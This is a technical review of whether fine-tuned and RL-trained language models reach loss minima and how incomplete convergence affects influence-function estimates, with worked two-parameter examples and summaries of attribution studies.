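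In five models with public checkpoints, sharpness rose as the pretraining learning rate fell, and later checkpoints generally forgot more when fine-tuned at a high learning rate. This is the proposed cause of catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found that, after instruction tuning, OLMo-1B scored over 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks when pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than when pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

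It is unsettled whether a falling learning rate causes sharpness. When Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining a 3-billion-weight model for 2,000 steps, sharpness developed in much the same way with and without a falling learning rate. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change of training data interfered. Springer and colleagues found that small models became more sensitive to noise as the number of training tokens grew, even though their learning rates had all fallen to zero, so the final learning rate can't fully explain this sensitivity.

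### How much gradient remains after fine-tuning

Few published papers seem to measure the full-data gradient or the Newton decrement at the end of fine-tuning. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) reports logged gradient norms of 1.7 to 2.5 for a Qwen model with half a billion weights, over a run in which the loss fell from 0.36 to 0.29. For OLMo-1B with low-rank adapters, the norm settled at about 0.5. These are probably mini-batch norms, and the adapter figure covers only the added weights, so we can't tell from them which model was closer to a minimum.

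Loss curves give indirect evidence. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments from an AI company, models made one pass over Tülu 3 and part of a reasoning data set. With full fine-tuning, the loss fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a line, each doubling of the run lowers the loss by the same amount, so the curve gives no sign of a nearby minimum. (The plotted line takes the best learning rate at each step, so it doesn't describe a single run.)

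### Low-rank adapters

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. They freeze a pretrained matrix W₀ and add a product of two thin matrices, so that W = W₀ + sBA. Here s is a fixed scale, B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r is often as small as 8.

An adapter can be at an exact minimum while the gradient over all the weights is large. *LoRA-Pro* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) derives the gradients for A and B as sBᵀg and sgAᵀ, where g is the gradient for the whole matrix W. Both are zero if the columns of g are perpendicular to those of B and the rows of g are perpendicular to those of A, however large g is. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, the values of g that meet both conditions form a space of 4,088² dimensions, which is 99.6 per cent of the total.

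If fine-tuning can change only x in the two-parameter example, the point (0, 1) is an exact minimum, with zero gradient and a curvature of 10. Over both weights, the gradient still has length 0.04 and the Newton decrement is 0.08. Curvature can also depend on which weights are included. *Flat-LoRA* (2024) warns that a good solution among the adapter weights may lie in a sharply curved region of the full weight space.

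Even within the adapter, the minimum isn't isolated. As in any pair of linear layers, a change to A can cancel any invertible change to B, so the Hessian at a minimum has at least r² zero eigenvalues, or 64 when r is 8. A uniform penalty on the squared entries of A and B removes some of these flat directions but leaves the rotations. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that every stationary point with this penalty has BᵀB = AAᵀ. An auditor can check this equality from the adapter file alone, and an adapter that violates it is not at a stationary point. The test doesn't apply to AdamW's weight decay, which corresponds to a different penalty strength for each weight.

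Training could also settle at a minimum that is not the best one. Zhang and colleagues show that a high enough rank rules this out for a single adapted matrix. Their condition requires a rank more than (κ − 1)² times that of the best solution, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature along low-rank changes. This factor is 4 when κ = 3, but about a million when κ = 1,000, as in the two-parameter example, and no practical adapter could satisfy that.

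The proof also makes a strong assumption, that curvature is positive along every low-rank change. Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* that the loss depends on a change to a frozen layer only through the product of that change with the layer's inputs. If the inputs have no component in some direction, a change that acts only on that direction has zero curvature. Their theorem avoids the curvature assumption but doesn't exclude poor local minima. In *Randomized Asymmetric Chain of LoRA* (2024), Malinovsky, Michieli and colleagues ran LoRA on a small quadratic problem, and it converged to a stationary point far from the full problem's minimum.

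LoRA's effect on performance is disputed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights solved 59 per cent of grade-school maths problems after full fine-tuning and 42 per cent after LoRA. Thinking Machines found almost no difference in loss on typical fine-tuning datasets when the rank was high and each method used its own best learning rate, which was about ten times higher for LoRA. Even when the losses are similar, the gradient over the frozen weights need not be zero.

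### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it has a fixed loss function. The loss for each pair is −log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and z is proportional to how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The slope in z is −(1 − σ(z)), which approaches zero as z grows but never reaches it. If the model can satisfy every preference at once, the loss can therefore keep falling and has no minimum at finite z.

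In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a reward function scores them. The answers change as the weights change, so there is no fixed data set over which to average a gradient. A fixed objective still exists if the reward function stays the same:

J(θ) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_θ is the distribution of the model's answers, π_ref is that of a reference model, usually the one from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Training tries to maximize J. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the following quantity averages to zero over the model's own answers:

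[r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] ∇log π_θ(y|x).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives that, if the model could represent any distribution, the best one would be proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.5. The optimum gives the better answer a probability of 0.88, and the bracket then equals 0.72 for both answers. At this optimum the bracket is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so its spread over sampled answers shows how far a model is from the optimum. A real network can be stationary without reaching this optimum, because its weights can't adjust each answer's probability separately.

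There is only indirect evidence on whether reinforcement learning runs reach a stationary point. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the rate of correct answers as an S-shaped curve that levels off as compute grows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reaching the plateau usually takes far more compute than most budget-limited runs use, which suggests that those runs end while reward is still rising.

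A plateau wouldn't prove that a run had reached the best policy either. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero when the model's answers to it receive nearly equal rewards. A model that fails a problem on every attempt therefore learns nothing from the reward, although a better policy may exist.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares the widely used PPO with another algorithm for the penalized objective and finds similar final rewards on two tasks. Both algorithms could have reached the same optimum or stopped equally short of it. When the researchers varied the penalty strength, runs that ended further from the starting model didn't always have higher reward. They would have if every run had reached its exact optimum. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to noise in training.

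### Early stopping as a penalty

Stopping early has an effect similar to training to the minimum with an added penalty on distance from the starting weights θ₀. On a quadratic loss L, t steps of gradient descent at learning rate η cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of the distance to the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector with positive eigenvalue h. The penalized loss L + ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² has its minimum at a fraction h/(h + λ) of the same distance.

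With λ = 1/(ηt), both fractions are near 1 in steep directions and near ηht in flat ones. In directions between these, they differ by up to about 20 percentage points when ηh is small. At h = 2.5λ, for example, gradient descent has covered 92 per cent of the distance, while the penalized minimum lies at 71 per cent.

The two-parameter run started at (1, 0) and stopped at (0, 1) after about 223 steps, for which the rule gives λ = 0.045. A penalty of 0.04 fits slightly better and puts the minimum at (0.004, 1). Including that penalty changes the gradient at the stopping point from (0, −0.04) to (−0.04, 0). The gradient has the same length but now points along the steep direction, so the Newton decrement falls from 0.08 to 0.00008. A tool that included the penalty could treat the stopped model as very nearly at a minimum.

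Early stopping matches a penalty of strength λ only approximately, because no single λ fits every direction. Gradient descent barely restrains movement in steep directions, so the matching penalty there is close to zero. Along a direction of negative curvature the comparison can fail completely, because gradient descent moves a finite distance in t steps, while the penalized loss has no minimum unless λ exceeds the size of the negative eigenvalue. Momentum, AdamW's rescaling and curvature that changes during the run add other differences. If developers choose the stopping time from held-out loss, removing a training example can also change when training stops, and a fixed penalty does not capture this effect.

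### Checking a given checkpoint

A useful check of whether a model is at a minimum must use the data and loss from the stage in question, including any penalty in that loss. For a reinforcement-learning stage, the data must be fresh answers from the final model. For an adapter, the auditor should find out whether the tool treats all the weights as variable or only the matrices A and B, and compute the gradient for the same set.

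To separate the gradient from sampling noise, the auditor can compute average gradients g₁ and g₂ over two large, independent samples of the training data. The expected value of g₁·g₂ is ‖g‖², because the errors in the two samples are independent. The squared length of a single average would also include the noise term V/B. With the earlier values of V = 100 and ‖g‖ = 0.04, a single sample would need 62,500 examples to reduce that term to ‖g‖². Repeating the calculation over several pairs of samples gives a standard error. A result within that error of zero means only that the samples were too small to detect a gradient.

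Comparing gradients from successive training steps does not reliably show whether a model has converged. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), a study of speech language models, found that the gradients had low similarity both early in training and after successful convergence, and high similarity in some failed runs.

To estimate the Newton decrement, the auditor solves (H + λI)v = g₂ with an iterative method that needs only Hessian-vector products, then computes ½g₁·v. Using both samples again keeps noise from inflating the estimate. The damping term λI lowers the estimate, however. In the two-parameter example, λ = 0.01 gives 0.04 instead of 0.08. The calculation is worth repeating with smaller values of λ to see whether the estimate keeps growing. If the solver finds a direction of negative curvature in H, the checkpoint is not at a minimum. Using the Gauss-Newton Hessian in place of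 H would hide any negative curvature.

How small the decrement should be depends on the use. If removing a training example would change the loss by 0.001, a remaining loss of 0.08 is large.

An auditor can check whether a model is at a minimum by training it a little longer, which requires no second derivatives. The auditor resumes from the saved weights and optimizer state, keeps the learning rate at its last nonzero value, and compares the loss on a large fixed sample before and after. The rate is held constant because lowering it would reduce the loss just by damping the weights' oscillation along steep directions. Recomputing the quantity of interest, such as an influence score, also helps because that quantity may change even when the loss hardly does.

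Continuing training can show that a model was not at a minimum, but a small drop in loss doesn't show that it was close to one. In the two-parameter example, fifty more steps at the original learning rate lower the loss only from 0.080 to 0.072, although the minimum loss is zero.

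## Influence functions and the question they answer away from a minimum

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate how removing one training example would change a model, usually a linear model fitted to a small data set. The standard derivation assumes a minimum at two steps, but the formula can be evaluated at any weights where the Hessian is invertible.

### Where the derivation uses the minimum

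Let L be the average loss over N training examples, and let ℓ_z be the loss on one of them, z. Reducing the weight of z by ε changes the training loss to L − εℓ_z. When ε reaches 1/N, z no longer contributes. Let θ(ε) be the minimum of the changed loss, with θ(0) = θ*, the trained weights. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so for every small ε

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ_z(θ(ε)) = 0.

This line uses the zero gradient. At ε = 0 it reduces to g = 0, which is false for a model that stopped early. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

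Hθ′(0) − g_z = 0,

where g_z is the gradient of ℓ_z at θ*. Solving for θ′(0) uses an invertible Hessian:

θ′(0) = H⁻¹g_z.

The implicit function theorem guarantees a smooth curve θ(ε) near θ* if H is invertible. If every eigenvalue of H is positive, the points on the curve close to θ* are also minima.

Removing z therefore moves the weights by about H⁻¹g_z/N. This shift changes any measured quantity m, such as the loss on a test prompt, by about ∇m·H⁻¹g_z/N, which is the influence score. An auditor can do the difficult calculation, H⁻¹∇m, once per prompt and then score every training example by taking the dot product of that result with the example's gradient.

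Recent safety papers make the same assumptions. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, assumes that the loss is strongly convex and that the trained model is at its exact minimum. *IF-CPS* (2026), which traces safety failures in software-controlled physical systems to training data, differentiates the equation that sets the loss gradient to zero.

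### The missing term

The gradient g does not appear in the final formula, but it does affect what retraining would do. In an appendix, Koh and Liang consider a Newton step from unfinished weights after z has lost weight ε. If H_z is the Hessian of ℓ_z, the step is

−(H − εH_z)⁻¹(g − εg_z) = −H⁻¹g + εH⁻¹g_z − εH⁻¹H_zH⁻¹g,

plus terms in ε². The part −H⁻¹g is the Newton step δ on the full data. It reflects further training and is the same whichever example loses weight. The part εH⁻¹g_z is the influence estimate. Koh and Liang drop the remaining part because g is small near a minimum.

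The dropped part is proportional to ε, just like the influence estimate, so a larger data set doesn't make it relatively smaller. Since δ = −H⁻¹g, the two parts that depend on z add up to

εH⁻¹(g_z + H_zδ).

To first order, g_z + H_zδ is the example's gradient at the end of the Newton step. The example's effect on a finished model depends on its gradient at the point where training would have ended if it had continued, but the influence function uses its gradient at the point where training stopped.

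In the two-parameter example, this can reverse the sign. Suppose the loss is an average over 100 examples, where an example with label a has loss ½·10·x² + ½·0.01·(y − a)², and the labels average 5. This average equals the earlier loss plus a constant. At the stopping point (0, 1), the loss on an example labelled 3 has gradient 0.01·(1 − 3) = −0.02 along y. Dividing by the curvature of 0.01 and by N = 100 gives −0.02, so the influence function predicts that removing this example will lower y by 0.02.

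The remaining labels average 497/99, so training to the minimum without the example would give a y of about 5.02 instead of 5. The example pushes y toward its own label of 3, which means up from the current value of 1 but down from the minimum at 5. Adding the missing term H_zδ = 0.01·4 = 0.04 changes the example's gradient from −0.02 to 0.02 and gives the right answer. Without that term, the estimate has the wrong sign for every example with a label between 1 and 5.

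Negative curvature causes a separate error. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.1, the formula divides by −0.1 and predicts a move opposite to the one gradient descent would start to make, because it is tracking a saddle point instead of a minimum. Damping restores the sign if it exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, but that can be large. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a smallest eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier whose training penalty was around 0.0001.

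### Early tests and the claim of fragility

Koh and Liang tested the formula on their damped image classifier, which had not converged after 500,000 iterations. The classifier was a convolutional network for handwritten digits with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of the MNIST data set. For one misclassified test image, they removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, each time training for 30,000 more steps from the existing weights. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

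This is good evidence that the method can work without exact convergence, but the network may have been close to a minimum. Another 500,000 iterations, each using the full training set, lowered the training loss only from 0.14 to 0.12. A correlation is also unaffected by any change common to all 100 runs, such as the average effect of longer training. The most influential examples are the easiest to test, because their effects are largest relative to the noise of retraining.

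Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, again compared influence estimates with retraining from the trained weights, in a wider set of tests. On Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, a small network trained with weight decay gave a rank correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

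On MNIST, the Pearson correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 for a small convolutional network and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. For LeNet, an early convolutional network, it was 0.83 for that image but 0.28 for an image of median loss. Weight decay didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation for one network was 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without it.

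Basu and colleagues' largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and the correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15. As a check, they trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on another rose by 0.066. This shift would have little effect on the correlations if every retraining run used the same batches, because much of it would be common to all runs. If the batches differed, the shift would vary between runs and could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. We can't tell from the low correlations whether the influence estimates or the retraining results were at fault.

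Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also questioned the retraining test in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. However, they retrained only the top layer. With the lower layers fixed, the usual classification loss is convex in the remaining weights, so depth was less likely to affect the result. On larger data sets, their correlations also fell sharply as the networks grew.

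*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test. Because initial weights and batch order are random, one data set produces a distribution of models, and removing one example barely moves that distribution. The results of a single retraining run per example can therefore correlate poorly with a method's predictions, even when the method predicts the average shift well.

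They also prove that influence functions don't need a convex loss. Under their assumptions, differentiating through the training steps gives, in the limit of long training, the influence formula plus a component in flat directions. The run must converge to a local minimum, and they expect the derivative to diverge if it converges to a saddle instead. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a language model whose training stopped when the budget ran out. Noise also can't explain the wrong sign in the two-parameter example, because that example has no randomness.

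### Five sources of disagreement

In the most detailed analysis, Bae and colleagues (2022) go from leave-one-out retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time, and measure how far the model's outputs move at each step. The total disagreement between the two methods can't exceed the sum of the five distances. The first three distances, which they call "gaps", come from asking a different question, and the last two, which they call "errors", come from approximation.

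| Source | What changes at this step | Perceptron, FashionMNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Transformer, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained weights instead of the original random ones | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Retraining adds the penalty ½λ‖θ − θ*‖², which corresponds to damping | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | A loss that is already at its minimum at θ* replaces the training loss | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
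| Linearization error | Linear and quadratic approximations replace the network and its loss | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate iterative method replaces the exact solution | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The numbers are average distances between output vectors on the training data. They can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the models have different outputs. For logistic regression trained to convergence with a penalty, all five distances were zero to three decimal places.

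The warm-start gap exists because a network's loss has many minima. Retraining from the original random weights (a cold start) can end at a different minimum than retraining from θ* (a warm start), even if both runs converge.

For the transformer, a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five. It was 61.7, slightly above the warm-start gap of 57.9, which had a reported spread of 5.1. The researchers had trained this model for only ten epochs because it began to overfit. Each retraining from θ* lasted half as long, so the non-convergence gap measures the effect of five more epochs, which may be much less than the effect of training to a minimum.

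Bae and colleagues also varied the training of a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers. Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay shrank all five components. More damping made the solver and the linear approximation more accurate but widened the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with network depth.

### The proximal Bregman response function

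The last two steps in the table start from the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let fᵢ(θ) be the model's output on training example i, and let fᵢ* be its output at the trained weights θ*. The PBRF is the set of weights θ that minimizes

(1/N) ∑ᵢ Dᵢ(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ*) − εℓ_z(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ*‖²,

with ε = 1/N for removing one example. The sum penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data, −εℓ_z rewards doing worse on z, and the last term keeps the weights near their present values.

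Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i as a function of the output,

Dᵢ(f, f*) = ℓᵢ(f) − ℓᵢ(f*) − ∇ℓᵢ(f*)·(f − f*).

If the loss is plotted as a curve against the model's output, the divergence at f is the height of the curve above its tangent line at the current output f*. For the squared error ½(f − t)², the divergence is ½(f − f*)², with the current prediction f* in place of the target t. For the standard language-model loss, it is the KL divergence from the model's current probabilities to the new ones.

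A convex curve never lies below its tangent, so Dᵢ is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't changed. When ε = 0, every term in the sum and the penalty on the weights reach their lowest possible value at θ = θ*. The current weights therefore minimize this objective, no matter where training stopped.

The curvature works out too. Subtracting the tangent line removes the slope of the loss at the present outputs, and that slope multiplies the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton approximation drops. The exact Hessian of the objective at θ* and ε = 0 is therefore G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian of the original loss. All its eigenvalues are positive. Repeating the derivation with the new objective gives

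θ′(0) = (G + λI)⁻¹g_z,

which is the damped influence formula that most implementations use. The substitution of G for H is exact for the PBRF, but it may cost accuracy in predicting real retraining. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* tests a related formula for how a model responds to changed training targets. On MNIST, using G instead of H lowered its R² from 0.92 to 0.74.

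In the two-parameter example, suppose x and y are the model's outputs and λ is zero. When the example labelled 3 is removed, the PBRF minimizes ½·0.01·(y − 1)² − 0.01·½·0.01·(y − 3)² along y. This gives y = 0.98, a fall of 0.02, which matches the influence estimate. The PBRF keeps y near 1 and moves it slightly away from the removed label, whereas retraining would take y to about 5.02.

### How closely influence estimates match the PBRF

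Bae and colleagues trained each network and then removed 20 random examples one at a time. Cold-start retraining used the original run's initial random weights and batch order, then continued for 50% more epochs. The warm-start and PBRF runs started from the trained weights and lasted half the original number of epochs. The researchers compared the resulting changes in test loss with the influence estimates.

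For the multilayer perceptron on MNIST, the influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with cold-start retraining, 0.22 with warm-start retraining and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Across five image classifiers, the correlation was at least 0.81 with the PBRF and at most 0.51 with either kind of retraining. For the perceptrons, the correlation with the PBRF stayed high with the true Hessian, between 0.85 and 0.98.

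The retraining correlations are imprecise, since with 20 removals a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.23. An appendix table gives −0.10, not −0.55, for what appears to be the same perceptron. Both figures are consistent with the conclusion that the influence estimates did not predict retraining. The choice of examples may partly explain the contrast with Koh and Liang's 0.86, since a random example usually has a smaller effect than one of the 100 most influential.

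A high correlation with the PBRF confirms that the approximation and the solver are accurate, because Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that its first-order approximation is the influence formula. It doesn't show that the PBRF is worth knowing. The PBRF is also much less noisy than retraining because every example's divergence has zero gradient at θ*, so the choice of batch adds no noise at the start of the run. Some of the improvement from 0.22 to 0.98 may therefore come from removing noise.

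A two-stage test helps here because it uses the ordinary training loss. The researchers continued training once with all the data and once without the example, then added the difference between the two sets of final weights to θ*. On four data sets, influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with the results of this test, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for warm-start retraining. Much of the disagreement between the estimates and warm-start retraining therefore came from the effects of longer training.

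For language models the support is thinner. The paper gives the sizes of the gaps and errors for its transformer but no correlations, and the linearization error was about a sixth of the proximity gap, a far larger share than in the image models. (Later studies have tested influence estimates on much larger language models.)

### Influence as a short-term forecast

Schioppa and colleagues give a different account of what the formula computes when the gradient isn't zero. They replace the zero-gradient equation with the requirement that the gradient stay the same as ε changes:

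∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ_z(θ(ε)) = g.

Differentiating removes the constant g and gives θ′(0) = H⁻¹g_z again. This version needs an invertible Hessian but not a zero gradient. It is equivalent to subtracting the linear function g·θ from the loss, which makes θ* a stationary point. The PBRF instead subtracts a linear function of each output, so it leads to the Gauss-Newton Hessian, whereas this version keeps H, including any negative eigenvalues.

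Neither version describes a model that ordinary training would produce, so Schioppa and colleagues measured how long the estimates stay useful as training continues. They used BERT on a sentiment task and a ResNet image classifier. They reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training from a saved checkpoint with the same batches in the same order, and compared the resulting changes in loss on 16 test examples with the influence scores.

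For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then quickly dropped to around zero, while for ResNet it started lower and declined steadily. In a related experiment, the weights of runs with and without a small change to the loss diverged exponentially. The batches were fixed, so random batch order can't explain why the correlation faded. Mlodozeniec and colleagues could still reply that when runs are this sensitive, the effect of a single example only becomes visible after averaging over many of them.

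### Which safety uses need retraining

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't depend on exact retraining, and that the effect of longer training is usually a nuisance. This is convincing when people use the scores only to choose what to look at next, because a wrong score wastes only the time it takes to inspect one example. In their test, they gave random labels to a tenth of the training images and ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20 per cent found over 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, whether they ranked by the PBRF or by influence functions.

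The test compared these rankings only with random inspection. Ranking by training loss takes much less computation and might do nearly as well. When Koh and Liang searched for mislabelled emails, ranking by influence worked better than ranking by training loss, but their model was a logistic regression, for which influence functions are accurate anyway.

Influence functions are also reasonable to use for small repairs to an existing model, because the repaired model stays close to the present one. Schioppa and colleagues corrected individual errors by relabelling influential examples with the right answer for the test case, then fine-tuning on them for at most 50 steps. On the sentiment task, this clearly worked better than using random examples that shared the wrong prediction's label. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2 per cent on average.

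Choosing data for a new training run raises a different question from the one the PBRF answers. Suppose a developer wants to know whether removing certain biology documents would keep the next model from learning a dangerous skill. That model will start from random weights and train on the remaining data (cold-start retraining), whereas the PBRF holds predictions close to those of a model that has already read the documents. The developer would also remove many documents at once, and Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rises sharply as the share of removed data grows.

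Bae and colleagues include data poisoning among the uses of the PBRF. That seems right for finding suspicious examples in an existing data set, because people can inspect the results. But forecasting whether an attack will succeed requires knowing what model the victim will get by training on the altered data. Koh and Liang reversed a classifier's prediction on 335 of 591 test images by invisibly changing one training image for each. They retrained only the top layer, where the loss is convex and multiple minima aren't a problem. Their success doesn't show that influence functions can forecast attacks on a network whose layers are all trained.

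Retraining is also the right standard for a request to delete personal data, at least where the promise is that the model will behave as if it had never seen the data. The PBRF stays near a model that did see the data, so matching it can't show that the promise was kept.

After an incident, an investigator may want to know whether certain documents caused a model's behaviour. The relevant comparison is usually with the same training run, stopped at the same point, but without those documents. In the two-parameter example, removing the example labelled 3 and training for the same 223 steps raises y by 0.004. Removing it and training to the minimum instead raises y by 0.02, while the influence function predicts a fall of 0.02. To estimate the 0.004 without retraining, a method has to account for the training steps.

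## Tests of influence scores on language models

Computing influence scores for a language model requires a gradient for every training example and the inverse of a Hessian too large to store. All tests on language models therefore use approximations, and each approximation changes which conditions the score depends on.

### Approximating the curvature

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian and keeps only the entries that pair two weights from the same matrix. For one token, let a be a layer's input and d be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The token's gradient for the weight matrix is the outer product adᵀ, so that matrix's block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ddᵀ), where ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by a full copy of the second. K-FAC treats a and d as statistically independent,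 so it replaces this average with A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ddᵀ.

For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while A and S have 17 million each. Every eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S, so inverting A ⊗ S takes little compute. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each of them in another pass over the data.

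K-FAC and EK-FAC use the Gauss-Newton Hessian to avoid negative eigenvalues and add damping to avoid zero eigenvalues. Their formula leaves out the gradient that remains when a model is not fully trained, so for such a model they approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the response of a model held near its current predictions.

TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues published in 2025, first reduces the dimension of each gradient by multiplying it on both sides by random matrices, which roughly preserves dot products. In place of the Hessian, it uses the average of ĝĝᵀ, where ĝ is an example's reduced gradient. It also mixes in the same average over the test prompts, to reduce the weight of directions that all the prompts share. Finally, it scales every gradient to unit length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate.

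TrackStar estimates curvature by averaging ĝĝᵀ over the words that actually came next in the text. This average matches the Gauss-Newton Hessian only if those words occur as often as the model predicts. Any gradient g that remains when training stops also adds ggᵀ to the average. In the two-parameter example, if the labels have a variance of 1, the average squared gradient along y is 0.0017 at the stopping point and 0.0001 at the minimum, although the curvature is 0.01 at both. In a language model, individual gradients usually vary so much that ggᵀ is probably the smaller of the two errors.

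Gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score is the dot product or cosine between an example's gradient and the test prompt's gradient. The model doesn't need to be at a minimum, because at any weights, one gradient-descent step on example z changes the prompt's loss by about −η times the dot product. But most studies compute the score only at the final checkpoint, which assumes that the gradients there resemble those from the rest of training. Gradient similarity also ignores differences in curvature, such as the thousandfold difference between x and y in the two-parameter example.

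Gradient projection has made attribution possible on very large models. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion weights. In their tests on GPT-2, the scores better predicted the results of retraining on subsets of the data when the projection was less severe, so projection is a further source of error. They write that the Hessian of a deep network typically has no negative eigenvalues, which contradicts the measurements made during pretraining.

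### Curvature between layers

K-FAC and TrackStar ignore curvature between layers. In February 2026 Granziol and Juarev tested how much this leaves out. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, then by the same vector with every entry outside one transformer layer set to zero. They then compared the two results within that layer, which would be identical if layers didn't interact.

For Qwen-0.6B on Wikipedia text, the difference between the block-diagonal and full Hessian products averaged 94 per cent of the full product's length, and the cosine between the two products averaged 0.31. A model with 28 equal layers, and curvature as large between layers as within them, would give about 98 per cent and 0.19, so Qwen's Hessian is only slightly closer to block-diagonal than that model's would be. For a fine-tuned coding model with 1.3 billion weights, the difference was 121 per cent and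 the cosine was 0.004.

The coding result is harder to interpret. With a random vector, the contributions from inside and outside a layer are perpendicular on average, so the squared error and the squared cosine should add up to about 1. The sum is 0.98 for Qwen but 1.47 for the coding model. Numerical noise in the Hessian-vector products may explain the excess.

We can't apply the Qwen error to influence scores. Granziol and Juarev didn't compute any scores, and they tested the true Hessian, whereas K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian. A random vector has 27/28 of its squared length outside any given layer, while a real gradient may be concentrated in a few layers. Damping would also reduce the relative error, because it adds curvature only within layers.

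### Early evidence

Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to compute influence scores for large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used EK-FAC on models with up to tens of billions of weights and judged the scores mainly by reading the highest-ranked text. For smaller models this text often shared words with the prompt, while for larger models the connection was more abstract. Granziol and Juarev note that the method used a word-overlap filter to narrow down the candidates, which could exclude influential text that used different words. Reading the highest-ranked text also can't show whether removing it from the training data would change the model.

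Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether influence scores could find training examples known to be relevant. In one test they fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with low-rank adapters on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. Given a harmful answer from Llama 2, three influence methods ranked a harmful training example first in 0.1 to 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for picking an example at random. Comparing the model's internal representations of the answer and of each training example succeeded in 98 per cent of cases.

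Random error in the scores can't explain a result as low as 0.1 per cent. The methods systematically ranked harmless examples above harmful ones, perhaps because a few harmless examples had unusually large gradients. Scaling gradients to unit length addresses this problem. On the same mixture with Mistral, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first 96 per cent of the time, but only 16 per cent of its top 20 examples were harmful.

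Li and colleagues also tracked accuracy across fine-tuning checkpoints. Representation similarity stayed accurate as the model converged, while influence scores were inaccurate and unstable. They suggest uncertain convergence as one cause, but if incomplete convergence were the main problem, the scores should have improved with further training. The scores with and without curvature rose and fell together, which suggests the problem lies in the gradients. Those gradients also change as a model memorizes its examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of convergence from the other effects of longer training.

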